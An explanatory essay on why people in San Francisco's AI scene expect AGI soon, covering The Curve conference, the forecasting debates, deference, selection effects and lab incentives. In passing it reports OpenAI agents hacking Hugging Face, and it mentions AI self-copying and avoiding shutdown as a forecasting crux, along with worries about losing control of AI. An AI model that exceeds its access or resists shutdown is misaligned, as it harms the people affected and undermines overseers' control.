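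The Golden Gate Institute for AI's website for *The Curve* presents the conference's purpose as a question: "How can we achieve the best outcomes from transformative AI?" Guests need an invitation, which they can apply for. The organizers choose them for a mix of opinions, professions and kinds of influence. The speakers listed for 2026 include regulars of the scene such as Scott Alexander, Jack Clark and John Schulman, as well as the president of a large trade union, two members of Congress and the economist Tyler Cowen. Some sessions follow the Chatham House Rule, under which listeners may share what they heard but not who said it.

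The institute also describes what its guests share, beginning with "the expectation that AI will be a transformative technology". This is a much milder belief than the belief that AGI is near. Someone who expects AI to take 50 years to matter as much as electricity could come, but someone who thinks AI is mostly a bubble doesn't fit the description.

A condition like this can change the balance of opinion among attendees before any discussion begins. In an invented example, 30 of 100 well-informed people expect AGI within five years, 40 expect AI to transform the world more slowly, and 30 think it is overrated. If the organizers leave out the last group, the believers' share rises from 30% to 43% without anyone changing their mind.

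The list of past guests suggests which skeptics get in. Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, a self-described skeptic's map of the movement, names 33 people, from cognitive scientists to teachers. Only four of them are among the 50 guests in Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions*, which covers 2024 and 2025:

- Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who bet against Miles Brundage
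- Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who calls AI a "normal technology"
- Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe
- Ted Chiang, a science-fiction writer who is skeptical of AI art

Nobody on the list comes from the map's "neo-Luddite wing", whose members think AI may soon be abandoned like the metaverse. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who see AI mainly as a tool of corporate power, aren't on it either. The list leaves out most guests, so other skeptics may have come. But skeptics at The Curve usually seem to take AI seriously and doubt the predicted dates, the methods or the danger.

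### 2024: Newton, Marcus and the two camps

Casey Newton left the first Curve thinking that critics of AI fall into two camps. In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in his newsletter Platformer that December, he wrote that critics outside the industry think AI "is fake and sucks", while those who work on it or study it think it "is real and dangerous". He put himself in the second camp.

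Newton conceded that the conference had felt "a bit one-sided". The organizers had hoped for clashes between people who wanted to speed AI up and people who wanted to slow it down, but he didn't think he had heard anyone argue for speeding up.

Newton used Marcus as his main example of a skeptic. Marcus had published questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 later answered them all correctly. Newton accused skeptics of focusing on AI's failures while researchers kept improving its best abilities. Marcus replied by email that newer models had learned the published examples and often failed on slight variations. Anyone could settle this disagreement by writing new variations and testing the models on them.

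The next day, Marcus complained in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that Newton had associated him with the view that superintelligence might never arrive. He always says that AGI will come, "just not soon", and had told Newton so by email before the essay appeared. He also rejected the choice between "fake" and "dangerous", because a stupid AI can be dangerous too. People can use a chatbot that has no grasp of facts to write propaganda, and an army could let an unreliable system choose targets.

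Other skeptics were angrier. The journalist Ed Zitron called Newton's rhetoric "disgraceful", and the professor Catherine Flick called the essay "a classic straw man fallacy". Cognitive Resonance reports that when its author pressed Newton for skeptics other than Marcus, he named only Zitron and a blog called Pivot to AI. Both belong to the neo-Luddite wing, which comes closest to thinking that AI is fake and sucks.

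Marcus was right that Newton had misdescribed him, but Newton turned out to be the better judge of the pace of AI. Marcus wrote that he would "bet a lot" that returns on large language models were diminishing or soon would be. Within two years, such models were helping to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. In Marcus's defense, he had told Newton that any improvement would probably need more than extra data and computing power, and some of the later gains did come from new ways of training models to reason.

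They quarreled by email, in newsletters and on Bluesky, so the quarrel shows little about whether putting such people in a room helps. Marcus has been a guest at The Curve, but the institute's list doesn't give the year.

### 2025: Kapoor and Kokotajlo compare forecasts

The second conference came closer to what the organizers wanted. Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At The Curve, Kapoor compared this view with that of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, in a session that Leicht says lasted three hours.

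Pariser reports in *What I Saw Around The Curve* that the two sides agreed on much about the near future. Both thought the coding tasks AI could handle alone might quadruple in size within a year. Both expected AI revenue to keep growing exponentially in 2026, perhaps to $60–70 billion. They also agreed that progress in a lab takes a long time to reach the rest of the world. They disagreed about recursive self-improvement, which Kapoor's side thought was a long way off, if it ever came.

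The believer and the skeptic agreed on a revenue forecast that was probably too low. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning at a higher yearly rate than the forecast by July 2026.

The two teams took the comparison further in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published that November in Asterisk. The project had started in July at a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then wrote a first draft based on conversations at The Curve, CSET and elsewhere, and the others rewrote it until they could all accept it.

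They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, because people whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to switch to other tasks. Even Kapoor and Narayanan thought that "things would not be normal at all" if it arrived within ten years. They all thought AI would be at least as big a deal as the internet, but none would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

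Their remaining disagreements were large.

| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Kapoor and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon; they give no date |
| What happens once AI automates AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | Progress still depends on slow feedback from the real world |
| What do high test scores show? | Some are important evidence that AI research will soon be automated | Little about whether AI can do the job itself |
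| When will AI handle simple errands reliably? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Much later |
| How can people stay in control? | They must solve alignment, because other safeguards will probably fail | Other safeguards can do much of the work |

The essay also contains a joint forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". When *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028, so he could not have signed the forecast then. His median had since moved to 2030, which the essay attributes to events and a better forecasting model, not to Kapoor's arguments.

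Kokotajlo would have had trouble signing the joint forecast again after November 2026, when his group moved its forecasts sharply earlier. The two sides had agreed about dates partly because they met when the believers' median predicted dates happened to be unusually late.

The two teams also jointly forecast that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". That already looks too cautious, because AI solved a major open problem in mathematics in September 2026, although mathematics may not count as science in their sense.

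The forecasts reflect a disagreement about what limits AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls this disagreement "paradigmatic". Kokotajlo's group expects a self-improvement loop to start within two to ten years and overcome the obstacles that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss why it is hard to find middle ground with *AI 2027* and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

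They acknowledge, in a passage the joint essay quotes, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's later report on Anthropic is some evidence of progress toward that. It doesn't refute them, because they expect the worst delays to come from outside the labs, as companies and governments put AI to use.

### 2026: Toner's timeline and a cap on intelligence

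Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs CSET, told the 2026 conference that "long timelines aren't what they used to be". Pariser, who describes Toner as not prone to hyperbole, reports that she expected a basic form of superintelligence "soon", maybe in five to ten years. Many of the other guests expected it earlier.

Toner had spoken the year before about why AI is "jagged", or much better at some tasks than at others that seem equally hard. She suggested that this might be permanent, partly because people can check AI's work more easily in some fields than in others, and because many tasks depend on context that is hard to give a chatbot. Choosing a venue for an event, for example, may require someone to visit it.

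In 2026 she asked how capable AI would need to be to count as a "minimum viable superintelligence". She answered that it would handle text, images and sound, work alone for long periods and keep learning. Its abilities could still be uneven. It might still be unable to braid a child's hair, but she wondered whether that would matter if it was much better than people at many other things, worked much faster and could delegate to copies of itself. She didn't think building it would take any extraordinary breakthrough.

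The two talks are compatible, since Toner expected AI to be uneven in both. But anyone who concluded from the first that jaggedness would keep AI from becoming very powerful would have found little support in the second.

By Pariser's accounts, the general mood also shifted considerably between the two conferences. In 2025 he found a sense that automated AI researchers were possibly just a few years away, or "possibly much longer". In 2026 most people he spoke with seemed to think the process would begin in earnest in three to six months unless something changed. One panel took as its premise that clearly superhuman AI would be in use by the third quarter of 2027. An employee of a major lab told him that the labs had plans for keeping AI under control for the next 14 months, but that nobody had a reasonable plan for after that.

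Newton heard several speakers say that people may need to limit how intelligent AI becomes. They gave few details, so he looked for clues in what AI executives had said elsewhere. A cap might restrict the use of advanced models in AI research, the computing power a system can have or the number of copies it can run. No single lab or country could impose such a limit, and the US government opposed the idea.

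Newton points out that a cap makes sense only to someone who thinks superintelligence is possible with models like today's. It is hard to debate where to set the limit with someone who doubts AI will ever reach it. The discussion had moved from whether superintelligence was coming to what to do about it, and skeptics had less to contribute.

The Chatham House Rule also makes the talk of a cap hard to interpret, because Newton couldn't say who the three speakers were. Three speakers from rival labs would be better evidence of a spreading opinion than three colleagues who had already discussed it.

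### An experiment in changing minds

Before the first Curve, the Forecasting Research Institute tested what happens when people who disagree about AI argue at length. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute recruited 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were experts "concerned" about AI, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy or by other effective altruists. Open Philanthropy funds AI safety work and also paid for the study. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts.

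Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
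|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Each group's estimate moved toward the other's by about a fifth of its original value, but the concerned group's was still more than 160 times the skeptics'. Some of that movement had nothing to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI after GPT-4 came out.

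Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone didn't explain their disagreement. Both thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

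Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different starting points. Skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. An argument about a particular AI model does little to change either starting point.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the skeptics more worried, while the concerned participants would be reassured if there were none by 2030. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, from 22.7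 percentage points to 21.5.

Debate does sometimes change minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had done research with their intellectual opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. These scholars had mostly run studies together and could look at new data, while the 2023 participants were arguing about an event that might be 77 years away.

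The experiment is an imperfect guide to The Curve. It was about catastrophe, not when AGI will arrive, and people may change their minds about a date more easily than about how the world works. Its participants also met online. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that spending time together in person might make such debates more productive. People at The Curve do meet in person, but for two and a half days instead of eight weeks.

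### New evidence or the mood of the room

The guests had good reasons to be more alarmed in 2026 than in 2025. Newton points out that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had described their progress toward recursive self-improvement. According to Pariser, one lab leader told the conference that the hack had substantially increased his fear of losing control. More than 1,300 people at the top labs had also signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Most of them can't have been at The Curve, which had only a few hundred guests.

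Theoretical arguments typically didn't persuade the skeptics in the 2023 experiment, but they said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The hack was much closer to a demonstration than to a theory. If some skeptics at The Curve became more worried after it, they reacted as the skeptics in the experiment had said they would.

Forecasts had also moved the other way the year before, when Kokotajlo and his co-authors came to the 2025 conference with later medians than they had held that spring. This would have been less likely if the conference always pulled people toward short timelines. A month after the 2026 conference, METR published its evidence that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Guests couldn't have been reacting to the report, but lab staff among them may have already noticed the acceleration in their own work.

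There is some evidence that being at the conference influences people too. Leicht felt the pull of San Francisco's "hidden conversation" most strongly at The Curve, and writes that the mood there "has a way of drawing you in". In Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*, the organizers' collection of comments from 2025, the policy analyst Sam Hammond says the conference "helps DC wonks see what SF technologists see". He also thinks the groups have much to learn from one another, but here he describes San Francisco influencing Washington.

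Conversation can change a person's timeline. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one participant in a debate admits that their views have been "very influenced by whoever I have talked with most recently". After talking with certain skeptical friends, their median for superintelligence is decades away, which they contrast with talking to Kokotajlo. At The Curve, such a person might speak to 20 people in a weekend, and the organizers' choice of guests would influence whether their timeline grew longer or shorter.

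New evidence and social influence can also work together. In the 2023 experiment, one highly informative crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this was probably because participants trusted their peers to have learned something new, rather than because they wanted to conform. Trusting peers in this way is sensible, but it can go wrong when everyone has learned the same thing.

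As an invented example, suppose a guest gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, and the Hugging Face hack justifies raising this to 27%. The guest then talks to three friends who have each become more worried because of the hack. If the guest treats each friend's change of mind as separate evidence of the same strength, the hack gets counted four times and the estimate rises to about 56%.

New evidence therefore seems to better explain why opinion shifted in 2026, though conversations at the conference may have made the shift larger than the evidence justified. The published accounts can't show how much larger. Pariser, Leicht and Newton were all guests, and the organizers published Pariser's and Leicht's accounts. Guests who remained unconvinced had less reason to write about the weekend.

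For the 2025 collection, the organizers asked only a few of the 350 guests for comments. None of the eight people quoted at length mentions changing their view of when AGI will arrive. They write about new allies, unexpected agreements and practical ideas. Joe Allen, a writer from Steve Bannon's *War Room* who is largely opposed to AI, enjoyed the conference, though he called it "an incubator for ideological mutants" and said he had tried to avoid thinking too much.

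### The AI Triad at Harvard

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, has tried a similar exercise far from the Bay Area. It divides the debate into accelerationists, "safetyists" and skeptics. Tech Policy Press' *The age of AI anxiety and the hope of democratic resistance* credits this framing to Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor. In November 2025 he moderated the center's *AI Triad*, a public discussion with one speaker from each camp.

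The skeptic was Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which has criticized what it calls the mythology of AGI. A Harvard course on the same subject defines skeptics as people who "doubt claims of AI's transformative impact", according to the Berkman Klein Center. The Curve's guests, by contrast, are supposed to expect AI to have that impact.

Harvard included a more thorough kind of skeptic, but gave the three speakers only an hour. They also represented organizations in front of an audience, which makes it awkward to concede a point. The Curve gives people more time and some privacy. Zittrain is also on its list of speakers for 2026.

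The organizers of The Curve could easily measure its effect on guests by asking them on Friday, on Sunday and again in the spring for the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Guests who changed their date because they learned something should mostly keep the new one, while those who were swayed by the mood should drift back toward the old one.

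## What the cases share: evidence, selection, social influence and incentives

A guest who leaves The Curve expecting AGI sooner than before may have learned something there or may have been swayed by the other guests. The same uncertainty applies to the holiday party at OpenAI, the group houses and the survey of Anthropic's staff. Evidence, selection, social influence and incentives can each explain why a group expects AGI soon, but they imply different things about how its members came to that belief.

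| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | A case that fits | A case that resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Forecasts move in both directions as results come in, and well-informed outsiders move too | Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved later in 2025 and sharply earlier after METR's report on Anthropic | Ege Erdil's median was still 2040 three weeks after that report |
| Selection | People have short timelines before they arrive, and doubters leave | Ilya Sutskever reportedly asked job candidates whether they felt the AGI | Jasmine Sun spent two years in San Francisco shutting out talk of AGI, then began to take it seriously |
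| Social influence | Timelines shorten after people arrive, by more than those of similar people elsewhere | One debater's timeline depended on whom they had talked to last | Andrej Karpathy publicly gave a date far later than the ones he heard at parties |
| Incentives | People with more to gain give earlier dates, and change them when their interests change | Leopold Aschenbrenner runs a fund that can profit when other investors adopt his view | Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to warn about AI |

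Most of these cases fit more than one row. Sun's friends were changing their minds at the same time, which suggests social influence, but the models were also getting much better.

### Evidence

The simplest explanation is that people in the scene are better informed. They use the newest models first and for most of the day, and Todd's scoring found that AI has recently progressed faster than almost everyone predicted. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, thinks it would be wrong to dismiss them as charlatans, partly because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take their view seriously. He divides the view into three claims:

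- Within a few years, AI will automate most of the work of building better AI.
- This will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best people at virtually every cognitive task.
- Those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, where electricity and the internet took decades.

Williams points out that each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale. The evidence for the direction is much better than the evidence for the speed or scale. METR's report supports the first claim, though it covers only one company. The third claim has the least support so far, since the forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on output and jobs by now were right. Someone could accept the direction of all three claims and still think the transformation will take 30 years.

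Evidence doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because people with the same evidence can disagree widely. Erdil and Kokotajlo know each other's arguments well, and their forecasts are still more than a decade apart. Some people also believed AGI was near before most of the present evidence existed. Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement in about 2016, when no AI could write a decent page of prose. He had theoretical arguments, which can be good reasons, but he can't have been responding to the test scores and coding agents that persuade people today.

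### Selection among people

Selection can concentrate believers in a city without changing anyone's mind. Suppose there are 10,000 AI researchers in the world and 1,000 of them have short timelines. Believers want to live where they think AGI will be built, so 30% of them move to San Francisco, compared with 3% of the others. Believers would then make up about 53% of the researchers who moved there, despite being only 10% of researchers worldwide.

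- 300 believers arrive (30% of 1,000).
- 270 other researchers arrive (3% of 9,000).
- Believers are therefore 300 of the 570 arrivals, or 53%.

Believers are still 10% of all researchers, but their share among those who stayed away has fallen to 7.4% (700 of 9,430). Believers would be about seven times as common at a party in San Francisco as at a conference elsewhere.

Departures can widen the gap. If 10% of believers and 20% of others leave the city each year, and nobody replaces them, believers will be 67% of those remaining after five years. Anyone who surveyed the city at the beginning and end would see opinion move toward short timelines, and might well attribute the change to the parties rather than to the departures.

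Selection fits several of the cases. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often join from academia, and The Curve picks guests who already expect AI to transform the world. Selection fits less well for people who changed their minds after they arrived, such as Sun and the OpenAI employees whose beliefs Karen Hao says "dramatically shifted" after they joined.

Selection doesn't always distort opinion. The researchers who understand AI best might be the ones who expect AGI soonest, and they might move to San Francisco for that reason. Opinion there would then be a better guide than opinion elsewhere. We can't tell from the 53% whether this is so, because the calculation gives the same result whether the people who move are experts or enthusiasts.

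### Selection among arguments

Arguments go through a similar filter. In a January 2023 essay about their unease with very high estimates of the risk from AI, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety argued that people who find the case for danger convincing may spend years improving it, while people who find it silly usually go and do something else and never develop their objections. Newcomers then hear polished arguments for the danger and only offhand remarks against it.

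Another member of the group compared this to Christian apologetics. Apologists have an answer ready for every common objection, partly because far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it. A fair-minded reader who compares the two sides could get the wrong impression even if every argument they read was honest.

An invented example shows how far a reader can be misled when one side has found more of its arguments than the other. Suppose there are ten equally good arguments on each side, and that believers have found nine of theirs while skeptics, working in their spare time, have found three. If each argument doubles or halves the odds, a reader who starts at 50% and hears these 12 arguments will end above 98%. Hearing all 20 would leave the reader at 50%.

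The member who drew the comparison also gave the best objection to it, which is that defenders of evolution had ready answers to creationists too, and they were right. One reader of the essay added that the debate about AI is old enough for both sides to have found most of the good arguments, so it now matters less if one side has put in more effort. But a new kind of AI can lead to new arguments, as language models often have.

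The essay is mainly about danger, though its author also said these worries counted against certainty that AGI is near. The author still took the subject seriously, giving about a 40% chance that advanced, power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable by 2070, and about a 10% chance of doom. The essay was also narrower than readers might assume, because the author was partly responding to a set of views from 2016–2019 that perhaps nobody still held.

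Skeptics, above all Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, have since developed more of the argument against short timelines. If believers had short timelines mainly because nobody had developed that argument, a careful version of it should have changed their views. Kapoor's arguments don't seem to have changed Kokotajlo's dates, but that is one example, and Kokotajlo had been thinking about AGI for years.

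### Projects that take too long

Funders can also affect which arguments survive. A LessWrong commenter complained that they had talked to more than five funders about enhancing human intelligence, and that all of them said it didn't matter because timelines were short. Such projects are slow because any children who benefited would need decades to grow up. The commenter thought that most people with short timelines were repeating a consensus they had never examined, and suggested testing this by seeing whether they could hold an interesting conversation about their reasons.

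Others replied that people form most of their beliefs by judging other people's arguments, and that this usually works. The complaint about funders comes from one person's memory of a handful of conversations, and that person favored the kind of project the funders had turned down.

The funders may have had a better reason than fashion. A commenter on *broad timelines* argued that work aimed at short timelines has more leverage, partly because an early AGI would be riskier and partly because a world that still resembles the present one is easier to plan for. The commenter put the chance that AI research would be fully automated at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

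Suppose a funder accepts that 50% and thinks there is another 30% chance of full automation between five and 20 years from now. A project that needs 20 years to produce results, and would be useless if full automation came first, has only a 20% chance of mattering. To compete with a project that helps immediately, it would have to offer five times the benefit. This is a good reason to fund few slow projects, but a funder who says that they "don't matter" is treating a 20% chance as zero.

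The choice also affects who stays in the scene. A scientist whose work needs 20 years will look for money elsewhere, and the scene loses someone with a professional reason to argue for long timelines.

### Social influence

Belief in short timelines can spread from person to person without any pressure to conform. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that people in the effective altruist and rationalist movements were treating one another's forecasts as independent when "all our knowledge about timelines" came from perhaps the same ten people.

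Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance puts the odds at 1 to 4. If they read a credible report that doubles those odds, they move to 2 to 4, or 33%. If instead they hear the report's conclusion from five friends who don't say where they got it, and treat the friends as five independent sources, they will double the odds five times, to 32 to 4, or 89%.

All five friends in this example are honest, and the report may be good. The only mistake is in how the listener counts their views, and asking each friend where the view came from could correct it. Clarke therefore suggested that people say who they are deferring to instead of just saying "median 2040". A person who has spent half an hour putting their own numbers into someone else's model should say that too.

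In October 2022, Clarke and a colleague surveyed people about whom they deferred to on AI timelines (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023, *Deference on AI timelines*). The 91 respondents, all users of LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, ranked the three people they deferred to most.

The two most common answers were the respondents' own independent impressions and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Cotra had written a long report for Open Philanthropy that used the computing power AGI would need to estimate when it might arrive. Next came Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each named at least twice as often as anybody below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

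Respondents named five people far more often than anyone else, and those five weren't all independent of one another. Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. Some respondents who named a less famous person may also have been deferring indirectly to one of the five.

The survey has serious flaws, most of which its organizers acknowledged. Anyone could answer it, so the 91 respondents may not represent the forums' users, let alone lab staff. Respondents ranked people but didn't say how much weight they gave each one. They also had to decide for themselves how much they must have thought about a borrowed view for it to count as independent.

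That last choice could easily have inflated the number who said they relied on themselves. One commenter thought people might not admit, even anonymously, to having no view of their own, and that the survey might instead show whom people "claim to defer to". Another, quoted in *Did people say why they deferred to these people?*, admitted that their own views were "very largely affected" by the dates Cotra and Kokotajlo gave. Technical detail can hide this influence, because a listener who hears three good reasons for a date may think they are judging the reasons when they are mostly trusting the speaker.

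Deference doesn't always shorten timelines. The same commenter remembered Cotra's dates as 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's as five to seven years away, so people who deferred to Cotra would have ended up with the later date. In an older LessWrong exchange, a forecaster with short timelines reported asking readers for both their independent impressions and their final forecasts. The independent impressions gave earlier dates, so deferring to others had lengthened these readers' timelines.

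The Samotsvety forecaster noticed that people who move to the Bay Area often come to think AI is riskier, and suspected social pressure. Taking people away from their normal surroundings makes them more open to unusual ideas, whether or not the ideas are true. A reader replied that social pressure outside the scene is stronger and pushes the other way, because the subject sounds like science fiction. In this reader's experience, having friends to discuss it with made it easier to weigh the arguments properly. Both expect people to change their minds after moving, but they disagree about whether the move distorts people's judgment or frees it from outside pressure.

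People can also disagree with outsiders for social reasons. One of Clarke's commenters described "anti-deference", in which people who distrust Gary Marcus become more confident that AGI is near when they hear him doubt it. This reaction makes sense only if Marcus is wrong more often than chance, and few people who react this way have checked whether he is.

### Incentives

A 2019 LessWrong essay argued that money was pushing forecasts of AGI earlier. Leaders who ask for a large budget have to claim that their project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if AGI is near. The essay's examples came from earlier research programs, including the Human Brain Project. Its founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union gave it €1.3 billion, but many people already considered it a failure by 2013.

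Fear of a rival can also bring in money. Japan began its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to create AI with a new kind of computer, and spent about $400 million without succeeding. Some American computer scientists said privately that their colleagues had exaggerated the Japanese threat to win more support from the US government.

The essay also described how the field treated critics. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, attacked AI research in 1965 and recalled that colleagues who worked on it "dared not be seen having lunch with me". More recently, researchers had told Marcus that he shouldn't point out the limits of deep learning without offering an alternative. If critics have to propose their own route to AGI before anyone will listen, the only criticism people accept will also give them a reason to think AGI is possible soon.

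The author didn't think most of the people involved were consciously lying, and mainly blamed self-deception. A critic objected that the essay still used the word "lie", and added that most people they knew who expected AGI soon worked for nonprofits. The point about nonprofits weakens the argument less than it seems to, because a nonprofit that warns about AGI can also raise more money if AGI seems near. The author also thought the technical case for AGI within 20 years was weak, and referred readers to Marcus. That judgment has since held up much worse than the account of incentives.

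The sums are now far larger than in 2019. When Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in shares, or roughly $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). If that total includes the seven co-founders' stakes of almost $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is closer to $17 million. OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*).

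How these shares affect what people say is less obvious. One engineer's forecast hardly affects a company worth $1.5 trillion, so an engineer gains almost nothing by exaggerating in public. Chief executives have more to gain, because investors act on what they say. The shares probably influence ordinary employees less visibly, by giving them a motive to keep believing that AGI is near, like the one people have after they stop saving for retirement. The co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares reduces what they can spend on themselves, but they may still care a great deal about having more to give.

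In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects the idea that the labs talk about danger to raise their share prices. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. He adds that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed.

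This is a good answer to the charge that fear of AI is a marketing invention, but it addresses how dangerous people think AI is, not when they expect AGI. A professor can give a 10% chance of extinction and expect AGI in 2060. Financial incentives could therefore still lead people to predict AGI sooner. Sutskever's doubts about scaling, which suited his smaller company, show that such incentives can also lead people to predict it later.

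It can also be hard to tell who has no stake. In early 2025, Kevin Roose cited Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former AI adviser, as one of the people outside the companies who supported short timelines. By July 2026, Buchanan was a consultant to Anthropic, according to a copy of an open letter's signatures in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. A list of independent experts can go out of date quickly, though Buchanan's later job doesn't mean his earlier opinion was biased.

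### The letter about pacing AI

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the idea that money explains the belief is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of frontier AI companies that appeared on July 28, 2026. The signers wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

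The number of signers rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 within a week, according to an August 2 blog post (Willison, 2026). Dario Amodei and Sutskever signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and Coxon, who resigned six weeks later. People who wanted only to raise the value of their shares would have little reason to ask for a slowdown in the work that gives those shares their value.

Signing involved little commitment or risk, though. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, supports the letter and stresses that it asks for preparations, not for anyone to slow down now. He also thinks it is deliberately vague about the danger so that more people could sign. An employee who expected AGI in 2040 could have signed honestly. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so signing was unlikely to annoy an employer, although 267 of the first 1,134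 signers stayed anonymous.

Most employees didn't sign either. Mowshowitz reproduces a count that puts the signers at 9.8% of the staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI labs. The OpenAI figure may be too low, since it is based on 10,473 employees, a number taken from LinkedIn, while Fore had reported 4,000 that February. The count also dates from the first evening, and people have many reasons not to sign a letter, so we can't tell from it what the other 90% or more believed.

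The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports three objections from critics. China might not slow down, and big companies might want rules that keep smaller rivals out. The third objection was that the signers "could just stop," in the words of the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, since they included the people who set the pace.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual reply to Sinofsky. Each lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but a lab that slows down alone loses customers and staff to the others without making the world much safer. A person in this position can sincerely want a shared limit and keep racing until there is one, but a person who only wants to look responsible could also call for a limit and keep racing. The letter therefore counts against the crude incentive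 explanation, in which lab staff exaggerate to push up the share price, but it doesn't rule out subtler effects of money.

Some of the signers' comments are more useful than their signatures. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years testing AI's abilities at Google, wrote that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". Stephanie Chan, also at Google, wrote that AI had surprised her every few months however often she updated her predictions. If their beliefs came mainly from excited colleagues, they should have expected too much and been disappointed. Their surprise suggests that the models' abilities were at least part of what persuaded them, though people disappointed by AI would have been less likely to sign.

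The letter may also have changed what people were willing to say, because a worried employee could now see a list of more than a thousand others. John Schulman signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate. The chant at OpenAI's holiday party could have done the same for belief in AGI. Neither the letter nor the chant includes a date for AGI.

### Why the origin of a belief doesn't settle its truth

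None of these explanations can show whether AGI is near. One of Clarke's commenters remembered more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI was about to pass a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter talked to a couple of those people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. A dozen opinions had come down to roughly one, and it was correct, because AI passed the threshold about a year later. (The commenter had forgotten what the threshold was.)

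It is useful to ask whether people would believe AGI is near even if it were not. If everyone at a party would say that AGI is near regardless of the facts, hearing them say it is not evidence for or against the claim. Someone who thought before the party that there was a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 should still think so afterwards.

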